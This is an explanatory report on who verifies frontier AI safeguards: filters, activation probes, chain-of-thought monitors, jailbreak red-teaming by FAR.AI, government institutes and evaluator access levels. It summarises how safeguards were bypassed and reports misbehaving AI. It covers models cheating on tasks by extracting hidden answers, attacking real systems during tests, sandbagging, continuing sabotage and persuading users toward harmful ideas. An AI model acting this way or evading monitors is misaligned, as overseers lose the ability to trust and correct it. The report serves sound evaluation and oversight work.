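# Who Should Verify the Safeguards of Frontier AI Models: Outside Evaluators, Nonprofits and Public Rankings

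## What safeguards are, what developers claim for them, and who checks

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most people use them through the developer's servers, in a chat product or through a programming interface, so the developer can put controls between the user and the model. These controls matter because many of these models' abilities are also useful to attackers. For example, a model that can help an engineer find a flaw in a program can also help an intruder find it.

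Developers describe these risks in system cards, the reports they publish with each model about its abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical, the top level of cyber risk in the company's own rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Both companies released these models to the public in September 2026, arguing that safeguards prevent users from getting the dangerous help. Most of the evidence for that argument comes from the companies themselves.

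### The layers around a hosted model

A safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. A determined user can often persuade or trick the model into complying anyway, so developers also put separate systems around the model.

Filters, usually called classifiers by developers, are AI systems that scan a model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. Early designs used one filter for each direction. Anthropic found that an answer can look harmless alone but plainly harmful beside the question that produced it, so it merged the two filters into one that sees the whole exchange. Successful attacks by human testers fell by more than half, but filtering took 50% more computation. The company then moved to two stages, with a light check on all traffic and a more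 compute-intensive one on whatever the first check flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a version of this system that uses a fortieth as much compute as the merged filter and refuses only 0.05% of real traffic.

Other safeguards monitor a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through its network as it writes), which contain information about what it is about to produce. Anthropic uses a probe on these activations to screen all of Fable 5.1's traffic, and passes anything related to hacking to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. OpenAI has a similar system that pauses an answer partway through while another check runs. OpenAI also monitors the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, for signs that the model is acting outside its user's instructions. Developers also use slower measures, such as account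 bans.

Each of these layers can miss attacks or block harmless work. A filter strict enough to catch most attacks also blocks some harmless requests, and developers choose how strict to make it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had set its filters cautiously and that they sent flagged requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse across many harmful requests. Testers measure an attack by its success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it gets real help from the model.

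OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case that shows why the layers have to be tested together. An automated search found a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship. With the blocking systems off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, almost its normal 83.6%, so refusal training had done nothing to stop the attack. With the blocking systems on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI made further changes.

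### One claim, taken apart

The GPT-6 Astra card contains a typical safeguard claim. Four private red-teaming firms, which attack systems to find their weak points, searched for jailbreaks, and OpenAI reports that they found none that met its criteria. This claim describes only the result of a past search. Most readers will take it as evidence that an attacker cannot get dangerous help from Astra with a manageable amount of effort or money, but it supports that conclusion only if several other things are also true.

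OpenAI's criteria for counting an attack have to capture the dangerous cases. An attack counted only if it produced behaviour that OpenAI's policies aim to block and left the model able to do the work. For cybersecurity, the attacks the firms found were tested on ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, starting with a smaller subset as a screen. An attack that enabled another kind of offensive cyber work could score poorly on this benchmark and not be counted.

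The testers also need skill and time. OpenAI does not name the firms in its account of this testing or say how many hours they spent, though it reported a campaign of more than a month for GPT-5.6. Its claim is stronger on access, because the firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. Ordinary attackers cannot see this, so a failure to break in despite that advantage is better evidence that the safeguards work.

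The system on sale also has to match the one the firms attacked, and keep matching it even though developers adjust their filters after release.

The hardest condition to meet is that four firms' failure to find a jailbreak is some evidence that others would fail too, and there are reasons to doubt it. OpenAI's own searches on Astra found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, though the company says it then addressed them. GPT-5.6 gives a stronger reason for doubt. OpenAI reported that it had mitigated everything the private firms found before launch. Over the same period, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacked the same safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those too, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones. Anyone who had read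 only OpenAI's statement about the private firms would have been far too confident in the safeguards.

An outsider with an ordinary account can only send inputs and read outputs, which testers call black-box access. They could refute the broad reading of the claim by finding a single working universal jailbreak. They cannot confirm it, because they can't rerun what the four firms tried or read the exact policy wording that defines a violation.

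An outsider also can't tell which layer blocked a request, and this can hide a weakness. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio describes testing a later model before release with some of its safeguards switched off. An early variant rarely refused a set of requests about evading biological screening when the outer filters were off, but refused every time with the full production safeguards. Someone testing the public product would have seen only refusals, with no way to know that a single layer was producing them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a variant that also refused without the filters.

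### Why developers' own figures do not add up to a comparison

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI report on their safeguards in different terms, so their results can't be used to rank them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, and that the model resists an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 does. In the model card for Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) reports a violation rate between 0.00 and 0.02 on its own set of harmful chat requests, including jailbreaks, but 0.30 on AgentHarm, a test of harmful multi-step tasks.

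Comparing a new model with the developer's previous one can also overstate the improvement. In the Astra card, OpenAI explains that attacking systems wrote one fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models are expected to score lower on it. Part of the improvement therefore comes from how the test was built. To guard against a new model that has merely learned the test, OpenAI takes half the prompts from an attacker that it kept out of training. Even so, a better score than the previous model's doesn't show that the new model is secure enough.

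The meaning of Anthropic's phrase "no critical jailbreak" also depends on how it scores severity. When Anthropic proposed its severity scale in mid-2026, it noted that the field had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Its scale adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted tester keeps secret, scores zero on the last. Anthropic can raise the final rating at its discretion, but "no critical jailbreak" could still be true if a broad and powerful one exists that few people know about.

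The developer also decides what counts as a break. Trajectory Labs, a firm under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak, but it reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that all 11 consisted of requests its policy allows. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders have only its account of the transcripts.

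Two measurements of Astra in the same system card show how much a safeguard's score depends on which requests the tester thinks the model should refuse. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the model responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests and 97.0% of those with both peaceful and harmful uses. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards in place, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two sets of requests differed, and SecureBio has cautioned in earlier work that answers which escape refusal vary a good deal in how risky they are. Neither organization's results are wrong, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would have a more favorable picture of the safeguards.

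### Testing, compliance review and audit

People use "outside verification" to mean at least three jobs, which need different evidence. One is testing a safeguard, which means attacking it or feeding it harmful requests to see whether it holds. The evidence for this job is how the system behaves.

A compliance review checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, the published rules on which dangerous abilities require which protections. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards on a model as capable as Astra even when only OpenAI staff use it. OpenAI says it paused internal work that did not meet the new controls until that work complied. A reviewer would need logs and interviews to find out how much work that was and how long it had run before the pause, because neither can be learned by prompting the model.

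An audit covers the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. An audit in this sense includes the other two jobs and adds matters such as information security and how the company makes safety decisions. The paper argues for this wider scope because a model can cause harm without ever going on sale, for instance if someone steals it or if it misbehaves in internal use. Even a flawless test of the public product would not detect either problem.

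The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, treats third-party assessment more narrowly. Its report on the subject leaves out audits and regulatory compliance and sorts the remaining work by purpose. An outsider may check the developer's own tests, apply independent methods, or provide extra expertise and staff. The forum acknowledges that this last kind is less about evaluating safety claims. A developer can therefore truthfully say that outside experts took part in its testing even if they did little to check its conclusions.

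Passing a test also does not amount to certification. UK AISI wrote *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* before taking its present name in February 2025. In it, the institute judged the science too young for outside evaluators to say with confidence that a system is safe. They could offer only a snapshot of the system's abilities and weaknesses.

### Who does the checking

Developers' in-house teams do most of the checking. Anthropic ran most of its Fable 5.1 evaluations itself, and one measured part of OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100 data-centre chip. These teams see the most, but they work for the company that wants to launch the model.

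A third-party evaluator is any organization outside the developer that tests its models or checks its claims, no matter who pays. Some are firms that developers hire before a launch, such as Trajectory Labs. Others are nonprofits, including SecureBio, which focuses on biology, and METR, which measures how much work AI systems can do on their own. Governments have their own testers, mainly UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Government testers can draw on knowledge about national security threats that private testers lack.

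Some researchers test safeguards without an invitation. Shortly after Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator announced that he had bypassed its safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the bypass as fact. Anthropic replied that the published examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The two sides shared no definition of a jailbreak that a third party could use to settle the dispute. Anthropic has since opened a channel where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks, which the company itself judges.

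Publishers of rankings try to provide the common measure of safeguards that system cards lack. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, California, had tested safeguards for developers and governments before it announced a public ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For the ranking, it ran the same attacks against four developers' models.

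## How FAR.AI tests safeguards for developers, governments and the public

FAR.AI started in 2022 and published its ranking four years later. Testing other organizations' models is only part of its work. One of its newsletters, *From Discovery to Deployment*, also covers research on persuasion, honesty and sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. In the sandbagging study, one team trained models to underperform on purpose while another tried to spot them. The most promising method was to retrain a suspect model to answer correctly, though FAR.AI thinks the field still needs more reliable methods. The nonprofit also runs conferences, where its staff mix with the people whose models they attack. More than 300 researchers from universities, companies and governments attended one in San Diego in December 2025.

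In an autumn newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI announced that it had raised more than $30 million and planned to double its staff within 18 months. It announced its first office abroad, in Singapore, the day it launched the ranking in July 2026 (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, 2026).

FAR.AI tests a model when a developer invites it to attack the model before release, when a government hires it, or when it picks a public model itself and tests it without asking anyone. Whoever starts a test has a lot of influence over what it covers and who reads the results.

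### Tests agreed with a developer

A developer controls access to an unreleased model, so it decides when testers can start, how long they have and which version they attack. The testers report their findings to the developer, which chooses what to fix. It then describes the work in its system card, so most readers learn about the test only from the developer.

FAR.AI tested the safeguards of ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product launched in July 2025 that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI reports in the system card that FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks on the test and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of defence but not all. FAR.AI concluded that the product seemed to resist biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way. According to the card, the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning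 and use of tools, so an attacker who defeated the monitoring might defeat the whole system.

OpenAI used the same monitoring models a month later for GPT-5. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether each answer was safe to show. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the slower model had caught about 84% of the content it should have flagged. OpenAI did not retest the monitors separately for GPT-5, so attacks on the complete system provided the main new evidence that they would still work with a stronger model.

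FAR.AI's attack on GPT-5 took 80 hours over one week, about the full-time work of two people. According to OpenAI, FAR.AI found several partial vulnerabilities and one general-purpose jailbreak that got past some layers of the safeguards. That jailbreak would have let FAR.AI extract some information, but OpenAI says a real user who tried it would have triggered action against their account. FAR.AI also found a possible way to bypass the monitoring end to end, but it made the answers much worse. It did not find a jailbreak that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality output.

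According to the card, FAR.AI judged the monitor and some of the model's refusals better than those in earlier systems, but considered parts of the defences brittle. OpenAI said it was working on some of the weaknesses and would strengthen the system after launch. For the rest, it referred readers to a list of remaining risks. The list contains broad categories, such as users piecing together a dangerous answer from harmless-looking parts, and OpenAI doesn't link any of them to FAR.AI's findings, so readers can't tell which of the weaknesses FAR.AI found were still unfixed on launch day.

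FAR.AI's own account, in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, makes the findings sound more serious. It also says that GPT-5's safeguards were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. But it calls the vulnerabilities critical and says FAR.AI managed to "fully bypass all real-time safeguards", a problem OpenAI mitigated before release.

The two accounts probably describe the same attack, but each leaves out a detail that the other stresses. OpenAI does not say plainly that every real-time layer failed, and FAR.AI does not mention that the model's answers got much worse. How much worse matters, because a jailbreak that leaves a model barely coherent gives an attacker very little, while one that makes it slightly less accurate may be nearly as dangerous as having no safeguards. Neither account includes a measurement like the one OpenAI later published for GPT-5.6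 Sol.

The accounts also differ on when the fixes came. Both can be right if OpenAI closed the full bypass before launch and left some partial weaknesses for later. Neither mentions a retest by FAR.AI, so an outsider can't tell from them who checked that the fixes worked.

It is more likely that FAR.AI and OpenAI meant different things by a successful attack than that OpenAI softened an embarrassing result. The same card reports that UK AISI found a jailbreak that evaded every layer, which OpenAI was still patching when it wrote the card. A company trying to hide a complete bypass would probably not have included that. FAR.AI said it would publish more about the test after a disclosure period, which gives a developer time to fix a problem first.

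FAR.AI also reports finding critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and working with the company to mitigate them. Its newsletter doesn't include the hours spent, the testing conditions or a description of the fix, so this engagement is much harder to assess.

It has since become harder to compare a tester's account with the developer's. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI summarized the work of four private red-teaming organizations together and did not name them in that summary. FAR.AI may have been one of them. OpenAI did explain that it likes to bring testers back because they already know its rules and safeguards. In a safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it also checks the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

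### Tests commissioned by a government

FAR.AI's largest known government job is for the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission wrote the tasks, and outside groups bid for them in an open competition. The tender notice divides the work into six contracts, five of which cover specific risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

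A consortium led by FAR.AI won the CBRN contract, as FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The work runs for three years and starts with workshops where FAR.AI and the AI Office aim to agree on how an attacker might use a model and how much help from it would be too much. The consortium then turns those scenarios into tests and runs them on frontier models. It also briefs the Commission regularly on new models, incidents and ways to reduce the risk. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor under the manipulation contract.

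Because the European contract starts with the scenarios, the AI Office helps define the danger before anyone tests a model, and so has a say in which requests the model should refuse. Developers otherwise decide this themselves, and the choice can change a safeguard's score considerably, as it did for Astra.

The consortium also provides skills that FAR.AI would struggle to supply alone. SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, an AI governance group, models risks. Three subcontractors help with threat modelling, specialist CBRN knowledge and test engineering. A red team can see that a model has answered a forbidden question, but it may need a biologist to judge whether the answer would help an attacker.

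The public may see little of this work. The tender notice calls for evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. Secrecy makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them, but secrecy also stops other researchers from checking whether the questions are any good. According to FAR.AI's newsletter, the project will test whether proposed safeguards reduce the risks, but FAR.AI's announcement lists only tasks, with no results and no commitment to publish any. If the consortium finds a weak safeguard, it reports to the AI Office, and any pressure to fix it would have to come from that office.

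FAR.AI also works with UK AISI, one of its funders, and with an AI safety consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. FAR.AI's newsletters mention both relationships but don't describe any particular safeguard test.

### Tests that nobody requested

FAR.AI can test any model that is open to the public. In these tests, it chooses the questions and decides what to publish. The developer may not know about the test until it is over.

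In 2025 FAR.AI tested whether leading models would try to persuade simulated users of harmful ideas, for example in order to radicalize them. Many did so in their ordinary public versions, without any jailbreak. FAR.AI reported this to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and later found far fewer attempts in newer versions of their models, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. FAR.AI credits its disclosure with prompting fixes at OpenAI and Google. This is plausible, but the newer versions included entirely new models, such as GPT-5, that differed from the old ones in many ways. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the companies' other changes.

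Other weaknesses have lasted longer. In 2024 FAR.AI found that a certain kind of extra training could strip a model of its safeguards. It repeated the work on more recent models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI and found that they were vulnerable too.

In May 2026, FAR.AI reported that its attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, had succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain it tested (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, *Security Stress Test*, 2026). Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. DeepSeek could add filters to its own hosted service, but it can't recall or update copies that people have already downloaded.

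FAR.AI's policy is to tell the developer about a weakness the developer can fix, and to share unfixed or unfixable weaknesses with the wider community. Struppek and colleagues argue that businesses, policymakers and researchers need this information to make decisions. A company choosing a model for a public chatbot, for example, could pick a different model or add its own filters. But attackers can also use the information to choose which model to try. The DeepSeek post reports no exchange with the company and no fix.

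The ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also rests on tests of this kind.

### How outside evaluators divide the work

FAR.AI was one of several outside evaluators that tested GPT-5 before release. The table compares five of them, based on OpenAI's system card.

| Evaluator | What it examined | Reported effort | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Biological safeguards | 80 hours in one week | Partial bypasses, and a possible full one with much worse answers |
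| Gray Swan | Biological safeguards | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports |
| UK AISI | Safeguards, with inside information about the monitors | Part of a longer collaboration | One jailbreak past every layer |
| METR | Dangerous independent action | Three weeks | Judged the main risks unlikely |
| Apollo Research | Deception | 26 evaluations | Deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, against 8% for o3 |

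Only the first three were trying to break the safeguards. Gray Swan runs an online platform where many people attack a model at once, which gives its testing broad coverage. Its 277 reports described six distinct types of jailbreak. OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each, found that its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and attributed the other two to grading errors. FAR.AI's test was much smaller and looked for a way through every layer of defence. The two results are therefore hard to compare, even though both concern the same model and the same kind of harm.

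METR and Apollo Research test what a model can do and what it tends to do when no one is trying to jailbreak it. METR, for example, examined whether GPT-5 could speed up AI research more than tenfold or copy itself and operate outside human control. A model could appear safe in these tests and still give dangerous information to anyone with a good jailbreak. METR also pointed out that some of the risks it studied arise when a company uses a model internally, so the best time to guard against them had passed before METR got access.

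SecureBio works for governments as well as OpenAI. It describes its part in FAR.AI's European consortium as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from US CAISI (SecureBio, 2026).

The two government bodies test a wider range of things than any of the private evaluators. Both tested GPT-5's abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry as well as its safeguards. US CAISI did so under an agreement that also allows testing after release. In a post about its work with the two bodies, OpenAI also describes them checking its products for security flaws. UK AISI has also started doing work similar to Apollo's. It tested whether GPT-5.6 would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case of the model doing so unprompted. When UK AISI placed the model in the middle of sabotage that was already under way, the model continued it in about 1% of runs.

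### What a nonprofit can and cannot do

A nonprofit has no special legal power to test AI models, and firms and governments can also test public models without being asked. But a firm needs a commercial reason to do so, such as advertising its skills, and one that sells testing to developers may not want to embarrass a possible customer. FAR.AI could examine DeepSeek-V4-Pro and publish the result without a client. It still needed funding, and in 2025 it listed red-teaming among the areas that its existing donors did not fully cover.

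FAR.AI is also free to work for different clients, and it has done so. It has tested OpenAI's models at the company's invitation, included one in a public ranking, and taken a contract from the regulator that oversees such companies in Europe. This range of work gives it a basis for comparing developers, as it did when it judged ChatGPT agent more resistant than other models. It also means FAR.AI publicly grades companies it may want to work with again.

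Firms have an advantage in scale. Gray Swan's crowd made more than 28,000 attempts on GPT-5, far more than a small team could make by hand in 80 hours. Developers can also pay for large-scale testing themselves. OpenAI hired 19 people with biology doctorates to attack GPT-5 for about 380 hours in total, nearly five times as long as FAR.AI had.

Governments can get more access from developers, at least when the developers cooperate. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI let UK AISI read its monitors' reasoning and the text of its policy. Over four rounds of attacks and fixes, the institute found seven universal attacks, all of which OpenAI says it patched. FAR.AI found three partial ones in its 40 hours of testing. The difference shows the value of repeated testing with inside access, but not that UK AISI's testers were more skilled, because they had more information and began with an older model and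 an earlier version of the defences. But even UK AISI and US CAISI used queries that OpenAI had supplied, and OpenAI gave them their access voluntarily.

Unlike a regulator, FAR.AI has no enforcement powers. In the GPT-5 test, OpenAI decided which weaknesses to fix and when, and after the DeepSeek test, FAR.AI could only publish its findings. Under its European contract, however, its testers work for an office that can enforce the law.

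## What outside evaluators are given to work with, and what that lets them conclude

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it much more than a customer gets. METR (2026) lists the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought, a technical set-up guide and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR used these and benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research. It could not check whether OpenAI's models were getting better at evading the company's monitoring. METR says checking this would take deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional test before release does not provide.

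### From the public product to the company's files

A tester who has only the public product can show that a particular jailbreak works on it. They can't learn what the model would do without its safeguards, and any danger they find has already reached the public. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that caps on the number of requests can leave a tester with too few results for reliable statistics.

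Testers who are given an early version can find a weakness in time for the developer to fix it before launch. Their results can support the claim that this version resisted a given set of attacks, but not that the final product will resist them.

Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to find out what an attacker would gain by defeating them. A developer can switch off the filters, or supply a "helpful-only" model that it has not trained to refuse requests. Testers can use such a version to check a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, but not to measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards that ordinary users face.

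A model's chain of thought can help evaluators tell whether the model declined a task or tried and failed, and filter and monitor outputs can show which layer stopped a request. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and US CAISI filter scores, details of how the safeguards work and lists of known weaknesses.

A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of what it believes, as Anthropic found in 2026. In July it reported that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, apparently because they thought the systems were simulated. Anthropic based this explanation on the models' chains of thought. It later studied the most worrying case, involving Claude Mythos 5, by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real and rerunning the model from that point. The model still attacked, and stopped only when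 the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from its words alone. One set of its monitors, which read the chain of thought, would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them too.

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state indicated. Access to a model's internals can help testers find abilities or behaviour that never appear in its answers, but it doesn't show whether the developer's filters cover all of the model's traffic. Outsiders seldom get this access to a closed model. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried full access to a closed model's internals. Open models are the exception. The Future of Life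 Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares companies' safety practices, lists Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as having released the weights of frontier models.

Evaluators can use company records and answers from staff to judge whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusions. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received the unredacted report and a critical draft review by one of Anthropic's own teams. It also sent written questions and interviewed key employees. METR (2026) did a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6. But reading documents can't establish that a safeguard survives an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation.

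### When a model refuses everything

Suppose an evaluator with an ordinary account sends a model 200 harmful questions about biology, using every jailbreak it knows, and the model refuses them all. The evaluator still can't conclude that the safeguards are strong, because its attacks may have been weak, the model may not know enough to help an attacker anyway, or the developer may treat the evaluator's account differently from other people's.

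A developer can treat evaluators differently from other users without meaning to deceive anyone. In a post about its own security, METR (2026) mentions models with special settings enabled for METR, and others with identity checks or limits on use. Developers also act against accounts that look malicious, as an evaluator's account does when it sends 200 jailbreaks.

| Possible explanation | Access that would help test it | Result that would support it |
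|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | A version without safeguards | It still gives no useful help, even after many well-designed attempts |
| The attacks were weak | Details of the safeguards, and more time | A better-informed attack succeeds |
| The account gets different treatment | The account's settings, and a second account with no link to the evaluator | The same requests succeed on the second account |
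| The safeguards are strong | All of the above, plus filter and monitor outputs | The model can help without its safeguards, and informed attacks on normal accounts still fail |

The version without safeguards is the best place to start. If that version is useless to an attacker, the public product's refusals reveal little about its safeguards. If it gives expert help that the public product refuses to give, something in the public product is probably blocking that help. The hardest explanation to rule out is that the evaluator's attacks were too weak, because a more skilled attacker could still succeed where a well-informed evaluator failed after a month of trying.

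### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose a scale for describing what evaluators get. It covers access to the model, information about it and time.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators can query the model before release, read its raw reasoning, turn off its filters and use a helpful-only version. The developer also gives them the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and figures on how well the safeguards perform. The paper calls this black-box access because evaluators still can't see inside the network, though ordinary users get almost none of it. At AL2, evaluators can also see the filters' responses and the probabilities behind each word the model produces, and can retrain the model on their own data. At AL3, they can also study the model's activations, inspect the filters directly and read the developer's full internal test reports.

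The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a release that depends on the test result. It says developers can clearly provide AL2 today. These levels describe only what evaluators receive, unlike the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which rate how much confidence an audit can support.

The scale is partly an attempt to interpret the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. The paper matches the scale's three levels to three standards in the Code, but notes that the Code leaves room for disagreement. It also had to rely on public information about current access, so developers may be giving some evaluators more access than the paper describes.

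Its main argument for deeper access is that limited access leads evaluators both to miss dangers and to raise false alarms. They miss dangers because they can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and their results depend heavily on how good they are at drawing out a model's abilities. Some hidden behaviours are also very hard to find without access to the model's internals. Evaluators raise false alarms because they lack the time to repeat a surprising result or the information to interpret it.

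The paper cites several studies in support of the first claim, including experiments on open models. It mostly relies on reasoning for the second, but METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how such an error could happen. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, but considered neither figure robust. An evaluator who saw only the scores could have missed the cheating and reported an enormous jump in ability.

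### How much time and access evaluators have had

The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but tests before a launch are often much shorter. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, and they report that evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some commercial tests are faster still. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for developers, typically takes 48 to 72 hours, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In that time it usually runs thousands of simulations on at least two models. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit,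 so they can't run large evaluations before launch.

Access also varies between evaluators of the same model. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at UK AISI, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. Yet OpenAI says it has shared reasoning traces with METR and Apollo Research, starting with GPT-5. The UK testers therefore had less evidence about GPT-5 than about the other three models, which matters when comparing the four.

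Outside evaluators have had more time or more access in some work that did not have to finish before a launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a month in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR ran a second exercise of this kind from August to October.

In July 2026, during an internal experiment, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to its offices to study the agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. *METR's Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration (2026)* is based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files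 that the agents had exchanged.

The return visits improved the work. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps, and METR corrected a misunderstanding on the third visit. It had thought a recurring label referred to a phase of the agents' project, but the label was the name of an agent that helped direct the others. Even so, the investigators had far too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

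Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with an option to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Before the investigation was complete, Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. It was in a batch that Anthropic's first search had missed.

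### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

More access helps only if evaluators design the test well and explain what it measured. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 29, 2026) covers both, with particular emphasis on the "harness", the software that gives a model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after a mistake. A model may finish a long task in one harness but never in another.

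The playbook recommends a different set-up for each of three kinds of claim. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness and a generous budget. To compare models, they should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for each, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should make the strongest credible attack within the means of a given kind of attacker. Evaluators can underestimate the danger if the attack is weak or the budget is small, and overestimate it if the budget is unrealistically large.

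The number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) a model can use in a test can make a large difference to its score. The playbook cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI says evaluators should describe such a score as a lower bound, since the model might do better with a larger budget.

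OpenAI also wants evaluators to check for things that distort scores. A model may have seen the answers in training, found a shortcut or been given an impossible task. It may refuse tasks, which hides what it can do, so evaluators should report how many results refusals affected. It may also underperform on purpose. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this, the model answered correctly, but its reasoning in 52% of the samples showed signs that it suspected it was being tested.

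OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding agent, because many users will use them there. This is a sensible minimum, but evaluators will often need other harnesses to draw out a model's full ability.

If evaluators followed the playbook, readers could conclude much more from a report that testers found no jailbreak. They would know which safeguards the testers faced, what kind of attacker the testers imitated and how much effort they made. OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra card, published less than four months after the playbook, leaves out how many hours the testers spent.

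The playbook places much heavier demands on evaluators than on developers. It does not recommend a minimum testing period, or that reports list any access a developer refused. Its list of disclosures also has an exception for security and confidentiality.

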